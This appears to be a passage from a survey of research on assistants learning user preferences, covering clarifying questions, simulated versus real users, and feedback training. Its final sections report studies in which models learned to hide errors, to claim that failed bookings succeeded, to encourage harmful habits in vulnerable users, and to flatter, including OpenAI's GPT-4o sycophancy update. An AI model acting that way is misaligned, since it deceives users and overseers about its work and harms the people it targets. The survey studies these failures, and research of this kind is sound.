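6. REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value.

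Users can set the costs. In the question-answering tests, messages had no cost up to a word limit, and the cost then rose steadily to 1 at twice the limit.

For example, suppose the belief is 60% for one intent and 40% for another, a successful task is worth 1, and a question costs 0.1. The options are:

- Act, with no chance of a correction: 0.6
- Ask, then act: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- Act, and accept a correction that also costs 0.1: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96

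Acting first is better when corrections are possible, because the user then spends effort only in the 40% of cases where the first attempt is wrong. This assumes that a wrong attempt is harmless and that the user notices it. Asking is better if a wrong attempt does damage worth more than 0.15, for example by deleting a file, or if the user would catch fewer than five in six wrong attempts, which is a real possibility with code.

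### What REVOIR achieved

One test, ADAPT, simulates a household robot that cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles it had as examples and 56.0% for new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR. Without the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, roughly the same as always asking, with one-eleventh as many questions.

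The other test used ambiguous factual questions, and the gains there were smaller. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, direct answers scored 0.495 out of 1 for correctness. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions, scored 0.541, and REVOIR's best setting scored 0.553. A version that maximised information gain asked up to 9.1 questions per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 5.6, and scored no higher than 0.540. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 with the same word limits, while the information-gain version asked 8.5 instead of 9.1.

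REVOIR's planning used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct, which is expensive with millions of users. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

General reasoning ability doesn't seem to be enough for a model to judge when to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini used ReAct with more than low reasoning effort, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The models apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they had interpreted it.

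When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. With more than minimal reasoning, such direct answers beat every interactive method in the test, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length or irrelevant alternatives. Covering every interpretation is sensible for a short factual question, but an agent editing a codebase can't do this when the interpretations require incompatible changes.

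### CollabLLM: rewarding what happens later

CollabLLM looks ahead during training instead of during use, so it adds no planning cost when it serves users. For each candidate response, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward of the response is

average over simulated futures of [ task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score ]

Task success compares the final result with a known solution. The middle term penalises long conversations, λ sets the strength of that penalty, and a language model gives the engagement score. PPO or DPO then trains the model on these rewards. In the text-splitting example, both responses scored zero on immediate task success, because one gave incorrect code and the other asked a question without giving any code. When the scoring included two or three simulated future turns, the question scored far higher. Wu and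 colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and the amount of computation.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In tests with simulated users, online DPO raised the pass rate on coding tasks from 11.0% to 13.0% and accuracy on maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. On document editing, a measure of similarity to the target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The headline 18.5% gain in task performance is an average of relative improvements, so it sounds larger than these absolute differences. The trained model's conversations were also shorter.

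The user study is more persuasive. Each of 201 people wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model with the prompt. CollabLLM's users reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than users of the untrained model and finished 10.4% faster. They finished 15.6% faster than users of the prompted model, which one participant criticised for repeating its questions. CollabLLM sometimes repeated itself too, and one user complained of having to give it the same information twice.

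CollabLLM learned to ask clarifying questions more often, but sometimes asked when the user's question was already clear. On Abg-CoQA, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and about 28% of the clear ones, while GPT-4o did so on only 4% of the clear ones. The method also needs tasks with a known solution, which a company's live conversations seldom provide.

### Can models find out what a user wants?

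*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, July 2026) separates finding out what the task is from carrying it out. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a toy excavator, and becomes more specific as the conversation goes on. The assistant has up to 15 turns before it must commit. After each turn, it ranks 15 similar tasks in a separate conversation, so the candidates don't influence its questions.

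With the vaguest requests, 14 models on average put the right task first in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line coding tasks. Random guessing would do so in 6.7%. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have since appeared, so current rates may differ.

The number of turns each model took before committing hardly varied between the three areas. GPT-5.4 typically committed after one or two turns, the Gemini and Claude models after four to six, and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. Despite its longer conversations, Qwen3.5-9B found the right product in only 16% of shopping cases.

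Fifty people then took the assistant's role in the shopping task, using the simulator's least vague requests. They found the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. The study covered only five products, and the standard errors of 7.1 and 6.0 points make the lead over the best model uncertain. But people's average reward, which depends on the rank of the right product and the number of turns, was lower than every model's. The figures imply that when people missed the right product, they typically ranked it about eleventh or lower out of 15. They may have taken little care over the rest of the list after choosing a favourite.

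In a follow-up test, the models ranked products after reading conversations that people had conducted. Their median success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people. The models could work out what the user wanted from good questions and answers, but they had trouble asking the right questions.

Reinforcement learning on the shopping task raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 15.2% to 23.6% and reduced the share of cases in which the model was wrong but confident from 53.0% to 18.8%. The drop in confident errors is useful because a model's uncertainty can at least indicate when a question might help.

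### What a simulated user has to do

REVOIR, CollabLLM and the task-alignment study all rely on language models that play users. A user simulator receives a goal and must pursue it without revealing everything at once, react plausibly to mistakes, and judge when the user would be satisfied. In some studies it also rates the assistant.

Simulated users often break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked them on customer-service tasks and found violations in nearly a quarter of the runs that counted as successes. If a simulated user reveals too much, for instance, the assistant can get credit for understanding a request it never had to clarify.

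Even a simulator that follows its instructions may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In both studies, the participants role-played a customer and talked to the same AI agent as the simulators. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

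| Share of user messages that | Real people | Simulated user | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| contain polite phrases | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| contain a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

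The simulators were also too patient. A person might complain that a fee was ridiculous, while a simulator would politely offer a different email address. The simulators tended to give full names, order numbers and dates at the start, when a real customer might just ask for help with a return.

This makes the agent's job easier. In the larger study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. GPT-5.1 also overrated the quality of the interaction, giving overall scores higher than people's by 18% of the scale, though it rated task success slightly lower than people did.

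Simulation doesn't always overstate success, however. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks with no simulated successes, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants, and on tasks with three, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the gap on the tasks with no simulated successes is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time.

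Differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted results less accurately for the second group. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A company that tested only with simulated users would see a single success rate and miss this disparity.

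The choice of simulator also affects measured performance. With the same agent, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger change than many reported improvements in assistants.

### Training better simulators

Prompting a model to act more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling it to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fuller description of how people behave and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. By comparison, two groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

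A simulator can also learn from real users' messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the user messages in WildChat. They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulator but the same judges and training method. The table gives each assistant's win rate over the untrained one, where 50% means no improvement.

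| Simulator used in training | WildBench | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing model with personality descriptions | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The last column comes from 283 people who held conversations of at least five turns about a piece of writing. At each turn they saw two assistants' responses side by side and chose one. Training with the simple role-playing model had no detectable effect on their choices. In a direct comparison, they preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

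A larger fine-tuned simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the WildBench figure to 75.0%, but a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a real user. On maths and coding, the fine-tuned simulator had no significant advantage over the simple role-playing one.

These results also suggest that the real messages in WildChat may be more useful for showing how people behave than for showing how a particular answer should have been written. When Liu and colleagues trained models on WildChat answers rewritten after users' complaints, WildBench scores fell. When Suh and colleagues used WildChat conversations to imitate the users, WildBench scores rose. The two studies trained different models in different ways, so the comparison is loose.

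CollabLLM seems to be a counterexample, because its simulator was also a role-playing model and people still preferred the result. The simulator's instructions were more detailed, telling it to copy the style of earlier user messages and imitate typical user behaviour. CollabLLM's reward also included known solutions and a penalty for length. Role-playing simulators can evidently be good enough, but a high score in simulation isn't enough to tell when they are.

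Fine-tuned simulators did badly in the customer-service comparison. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had also trained on WildChat users, scored 62.0 for similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to difficulty following complex instructions. WildChat can teach a model how people write to a chatbot, but simulating a customer also requires following the details of a particular booking and a list of constraints.

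Dai and colleagues control how quickly the simulated user reveals its goal by using a second model to update the user's intent after each turn. They tested three assistants with 75 people, who described products they had bought, and with simulated users who wanted the same products. The assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with simulated users. Without the gradual updates, the assistants committed earlier and earned higher rewards, so the absolute scores depend heavily on this design choice.

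### Which conclusions survive the gap

Success with a simulator shows only that an assistant can handle that simulator. Comparisons between assistants are more reliable than absolute success rates, but they can also mislead. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a simple role-playing simulator and another with a fine-tuned simulator. When tested with the role-playing simulator, the assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With a second fine-tuned simulator that neither had trained with, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which only the second test had predicted.

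An easy precaution is therefore to test with simulators that weren't used in training, preferably ones based on different people. This is a useful check on results such as OpenClaw-RL's, which showed a preference being learned in ten sessions. The exact number is unlikely to be the same with real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same way.

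Conclusions about how often to ask are especially fragile, because most simulated users reply to every question. Suppose an assistant is 85% sure of the developer's intent and can't correct a mistake later. A correct action is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 0.85, while asking is worth 0.9 if the developer always answers but only 0.825 if the developer ignores half the questions. REVOIR still performed well when its simulated user gave dismissive replies such as "Just go with your best guess", but nobody has yet tested it with real users.

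Simulated users also start with a complete goal, even when they reveal it slowly. The real people in the study by Dai and colleagues likewise described something they had already bought. Neither group resembles a developer who starts with only a rough idea of what to build and refines it during the conversation, partly in response to the assistant's questions.

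## Helping people understand and teach the system

When an assistant asks whether it may rename public functions, the developer learns that it might otherwise have done so, and can mention other things it should leave alone. Most of the algorithms covered so far treat a person's understanding of the assistant as fixed. Some researchers instead try to improve that understanding, partly because people who know what a system has learned can give it better feedback.

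### A commander and three scouts

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a computer game. A person commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown 20-by-20 map. The mission has four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the person knows how much each goal matters, expressed as four percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by giving every goal 25%.

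The person can't steer the scouts or tell them the percentages. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects each of the three. The scouts assume that

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β θ·(f₁ − f₀)))

Here f₁ is the expected result on the four goals if the team's plan includes the route, and f₀ is the expected result if it doesn't. θ is the scouts' current estimate of the percentages, and β is how consistently the person decides. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to a plan with and without one route. After each answer, the estimate changes by

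η β (m − P(accept)) × (f₁ − f₀)

where m is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a route would gain 1 point for time and lose 1 point for resources. With equal weights these cancel, so the scouts estimate a 50% chance of acceptance. If the person rejects the route and ηβ is 0.1, the weight on time falls from 25% to 20% and the weight on resources rises to 30%.

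The scouts also assume that the person is trying to teach them. Someone who knows how the scouts learn would choose whichever of the eight possible combinations of answers brings the scouts' estimate closest to the true percentages. The scouts therefore compare the answers they received with the other possible combinations and adjust their estimate further. In the example, this lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on resources again.

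The scouts always propose the routes that look best under their current estimate. Uncertain proposals might yield more information, as in the DeepMind method for choosing comparisons, but Yuan and colleagues worried that they would make the scouts look unreliable. Best guesses also show what the scouts have learned. If all three routes avoid the suspicious devices, a person who cares about those devices can see that the scouts have the wrong priorities.

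### What the explanations changed

The scouts can also explain their proposals. The system fills sentence templates with the planned route and the estimated priorities. To choose a template, it models how the person's response to different kinds of explanation changes during the game. The person rates their satisfaction with each round's proposals and explanations, and the system uses these ratings to update the model. It also learns to shorten messages it has given before.

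This tracks the person's understanding only indirectly. Participants regularly moved sliders to show what they thought the scouts' priorities were, but the scouts never received these answers. So the system learned which explanations people found satisfying, which may not be the ones that corrected their mistakes.

The experiment had 135 university students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the routes. Another also saw the main benefit of each route, and the last group saw the costs and the scouts' changing priorities as well.

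| Measure | No explanation | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent share of goal pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Did people's picture of the scouts' priorities improve? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average length of the game in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The second row ignores ties, and guessing would score 50%. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in every group, so the explanations must have helped by changing people's answers. This is good evidence that the two directions of alignment can support each other. Full explanations gave people a more accurate picture of the scouts than brief ones, but didn't significantly improve what the scouts learned. Explanations had no significant effect on trust either, perhaps because the scouts always reached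 their destination.

The study had few participants, and its game had only four goals. The students followed priorities that the researchers assigned and kept the same for about 16 rounds. Yuan and colleagues excluded 13 students from the results as statistical outliers and left the effect on the team's performance to future work. The method also has to predict how each plan will score on every goal, which is much harder to do for a request such as making code easier to read than it is in the game.

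### BiCA and its simulated human

BiCA, which Li and Song proposed in September 2025, lets the two sides develop their own way of communicating. The partner who sees the map has a small vocabulary of compass directions, numbers, landmarks and commands. A network called the protocol generator uses the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty and its recent errors to pick a code that determines the AI's message. It tries many codes early in training and gradually settles on the useful ones. Each word reduces the reward by 0.05, which favours short messages.

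For each side, the penalty for drifting too far is:

penalty = λ × max(0, KL(current policy ‖ starting policy) − budget)

If the budget is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.3, there is no penalty. If the divergence is 0.8, the penalty is 0.3λ, and λ keeps rising until the divergence is back within the budget.

The network that stood in for the human had a 10% chance of revising how it communicated each time it received a message or guidance, and random errors changed 5% of its words. Li and Song report a 230% improvement in mutual adaptation, but the comparison system had a fixed partner and no protocol learning, so it could hardly have adapted much.

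More seriously, the best of the variants tested separately succeeded in only 15.6% of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the 85.5% reported for the full system. BiCA's most useful idea may be limiting how much a system requires a person to change, but its experiments provide almost no evidence about how real people would respond.

### Treating a person's actions as lessons

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a July 2026 paper by Lazarski and Fisac, develops the assumption that people act to teach. In pragmatic-pedagogic assistance, the person chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and the robot interprets them with that in mind.

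In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it only a 25% chance.

A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone building the wide shape would always place a block at the side, and someone building the tall one would do so half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

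0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The tall shape still seems more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Nothing the person does can produce the wide shape. The same problem arises whenever the robot's initial belief in that shape is below one third.

A pragmatic robot imagines a person who anticipates these reactions. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one −1. If the imagined person expects a literal robot that usually, but not always, picks its best move, the expected rewards are:

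| Person's move | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because this leaves no doubt about their goal. If people always choose the better move, a block at the side must mean they want the wide shape, so the robot's belief in that shape goes from 25% to 100% after one block.

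Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal when every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending any of them. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of actions on each side. The proof wouldn't cover the person who made one paperclip and one staple, because they lost 0.04 by sending that signal.

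The tests were calculations with simulated choices, and they show that the method depends on people choosing consistently. In the example, the robot's belief in the wide shape reaches only 40% if someone who wants the tall shape still starts at the side 36% of the time, but it reaches 86% if that rate is 6%.

Milli and Dragan's advice to interpret people literally when they may not be teaching is therefore still relevant. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This seems right for someone who knows how the robot interprets each move. Someone who wants the tall shape and casually starts at the side would get the wide one, a mistake the literal robot in this example wouldn't make.

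### Training people to give usable feedback

One way to make such assumptions true is to explain them to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle taking a coin but driving away from the goal, while the other shows it heading straight there. People who add up the points in each clip prefer the first, while people who judge the decisions prefer the second. If a reward model is trained on the assumption that people compare clips in one of these ways, but they use the other, it learns the wrong rewards.

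Showing people the relevant totals made their choices fit the assumed model better, but this requires knowing the reward that RLHF is supposed to discover. Training people to work out the totals themselves also helped, in a test with ten people per group. When people moved to a different game, the training carried over for adding up points but not for judging decisions, which is harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were also tired. Rewording the question sometimes helped too.

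People trained to add up points followed that rule more closely, but the reward models that learned from their choices did comparatively badly. Still, the experiments make a useful distinction by changing how people expressed a goal without trying to change the goal itself.

### Do people improve with experience?

Outside experiments, most people have to teach themselves. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report (2026), based on a week of Claude use in February, found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was 3 points when comparing users on the same narrow tasks, and 4 points after also adjusting for model, type of use and country. Experienced users also worked through tasks with Claude more often and delegated less.

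Learning could explain this gap, but so could differences between early and late adopters. People who got poor results may also have left before the six months were up. And Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

Following the same people over time gives less encouraging results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied 11,905 Bing Copilot users over six months of 2024. Individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0% to 2%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than these changes and were already present in the early conversations. Copilot's users as a group changed more than individuals did, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits.

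These results make it more likely that selection explains much of Anthropic's gap. They don't rule out learning, because the measure of completion was poor. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 62% of it, and the classifier often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no clear task and had just said hello.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people phrase requests in about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. They separated the task in each request from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". Their fitted curves imply that after 20 sessions, a regular user has tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most phrasing settled within three to five sessions. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with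 2.5% for everyone else.

Different users didn't converge on the same phrasing, so there is little sign that they were all discovering a best way to prompt. Habits could still change, as when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and their phrasing became about as varied as a beginner's. People whose early phrasing was more varied kept using the service for longer, though curious people may be more likely to do both.

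Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop experimenting because a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any prompt, so they can't see that a different prompt would have worked better. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people had a clearer standard because they had to reproduce a target image. Those with the more capable model, DALL-E 3, were more likely to reuse and refine their earlier prompts.

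For the developer, the more important skill is knowing which of the assistant's suggestions to check, and none of these studies measured it.

### Preference profiles people can edit

Written preferences, such as those in CIPHER and RLHI, could give the developer a more direct way to teach the assistant. This would mainly require adding an interface that shows the date of each preference and the conversations that led to it. Besides deleting a preference such as "explain every change", the developer could then limit it to one project or mark it as out of date.

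Such an interface matters because people rarely write these memories themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of the ChatGPT memories it examined were saved without a direct command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 95.4%, for 7,051 memory updates. Automatic saving spares people effort, but they can't correct an entry they don't know about.

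Asking the assistant to correct its own memory is unreliable. *HEAMS* (2026), a November comparison of six memory systems, tested 100 requests to delete memories and 164 to edit them, and most of the requests failed. It recommends letting people view and change the stored entries directly. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, suggests that each response could link to the memories behind it. Users could also restrict where a memory applies, for example by keeping something they said about work out of other conversations.

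A profile is useful only if it determines how the assistant behaves. If the developer deletes "explain every change" but the system still has the old conversations, it may infer the same preference again. A profile also can't show a preference that training has built into the weights.

### Who has to do the adapting?

All of this takes effort from the user. Hicke and Tomlinson write that chatbots place a "significant burden on users", who must find good uses and prompts with little guidance. Reading explanations takes time, as the longer games in the scouting study show, and so does maintaining a profile. What users have learned can also become obsolete when a company replaces a model. Zhu and colleagues report that some users complained their usual prompts no longer worked as well after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

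Similar trade-offs arise even when a system learns from people's ordinary work. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* discusses the criticism that people who only edit a model's draft never show how they would have written it themselves. Writing the whole text would be more informative but would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

People may also adapt by expecting less. A developer whose assistant keeps failing at large refactorings may stop requesting them. Complaints would fall and acceptance rates would rise, so the assistant would look better aligned even though the developer was getting less from it. In the Copilot data, the variety of tasks and subjects that each person brought to it fell by roughly 10% to 30% over time. People may have found what the system was good for or given up on the rest, and it isn't possible to tell which from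 the logs.

Supporters of bidirectional alignment can reply that people adapt to their tools anyway, usually without help, and that the framework includes learning to criticise a system and reject its advice. A small effort can also bring quick results. In the scouting game, brief explanations added less than two minutes on average, and the scouts learned the person's priorities noticeably better. Zhu and colleagues propose showing new users several ways of working and occasionally suggesting an alternative to a habit. They also think the system should sometimes adapt to people, for example by accommodating the prompts they already use after a model update.

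This reply is convincing when people learn how to express what they want or when to check the result, but much weaker when they change what they ask for because the system can't do it. A fair evaluation would therefore count the time people spend explaining, checking and correcting, and record what they wanted before they settled for less. When a new version can handle large refactorings, the assistant should tell the developer, since someone who stopped requesting them months ago is unlikely to try again.

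## When learning from feedback rewards manipulation or changes what people want

A system trained to reduce complaints would be rewarded when a developer gives up on large refactorings and stops complaining about them. Training on users' reactions can also reinforce behaviour that people would object to if they saw it clearly. This can happen when users approve of flattery or of work they can't check, or when the system changes what they want. It helps to treat these problems separately, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

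### Approval of work that users can't check

An agent that installs software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this case to analyse RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. They assume that the person judges each log by its expected value:

apparent value = sum of P(what happened | log) × true value of what happened

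The probabilities are the person's own guesses. RLHF then learns the apparent value instead of the true one.

In a hypothetical example, an installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 25% chance the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance it never tried.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | Success | 4 | 4 |
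| Failure, error logged | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Failure, error hidden | Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, because the user finds out only when something else breaks. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the user prefers a hidden failure to a logged one. Averaged over successes and failures, an agent that logs its errors has a true value of 1 and an apparent value of 1, while one that hides them has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 1.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. RLHF favors logging only if the user thinks that more than half of empty logs conceal a failure.

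Too much suspicion causes a different fault. Some installers print nothing when they succeed. If the user takes this silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, training favours a long log that the user never wanted to read. A developer going through a wary phase could teach an assistant to pad its work with proof of effort.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy hides errors, and overjustification when it provides unwanted proof. They prove that if RLHF favours an inferior policy over the truly best one, the inferior policy must show at least one of these faults. The result assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log. DPO has the same weakness.

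One possible correction gives the training algorithm a model of what the person could see and what they inferred from it. In four small tests with an artificial evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four, once by luck. The correction has limits even when the model of the person is exactly right. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds the hiding. Real users also differ in how suspicious they are, which a company would have to estimate.

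Assistance games remove the reward for fooling the user in principle, but something still has to observe the outcome.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains directly on users' approval. The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users and supplied ratings. After each round of conversations, the model trained on the best- and worst-rated ones with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that needs only single responses labelled good or bad. The new version then held the next round.

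| Setting | Why approval was misleading | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Travel bookings | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To report success, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on risky actions | The action felt good at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

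These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The booking case involves unchecked work, like the case Lang and colleagues analyse. The other three depend on what users enjoy hearing or feel in the short term.

Not everyone who talks about a harmful habit wants encouragement to continue it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

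A model can increase its average reward by giving harmful answers to even this small a group. Suppose a sound answer earns a reward of 1 from most users and −1 from the vulnerable 2%, while a harmful answer earns the reverse. The average reward is 0.96 if everyone gets sound answers, −0.96 if everyone gets harmful ones, and 1.00 if each group gets the answers it rewards. Targeting the vulnerable group adds only 0.04, but it doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98% of conversations as long as the model can tell the groups apart.

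In the experiment, it could do so from a description of the user at the start of each conversation, which sometimes included signs that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In a deployed assistant, a persona or memory profile could supply similar clues. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Learning from actual users otherwise brings training closer to bidirectional alignment, but it removes this protection.

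### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly declined. The models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so adding the data mainly made the problem harder to detect. The tests had often missed the problem even without the safety data. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, for example, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

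The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter tended to let this through.

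No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues describe the risky-advice set-up as unrealistic. The experiment can't show how many people would reward harmful answers, but it does show that if a few such people exist and are recognisable, a simple training method can find them without anyone intending it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

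According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

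Automatic evaluations before release looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' approval.

By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

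OpenAI then said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems with behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the episode doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The A/B test's failure to catch the flattery is more informative. The test's measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of approval the model had just been trained to increase, so a good result gave little independent evidence that the update was an improvement. This also weakens the argument from Cursor's engineers that real users expose reward hacking, because the small group in the test mostly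 approved of the model and users exposed the problem only after the full release.

### Sycophancy in newer models

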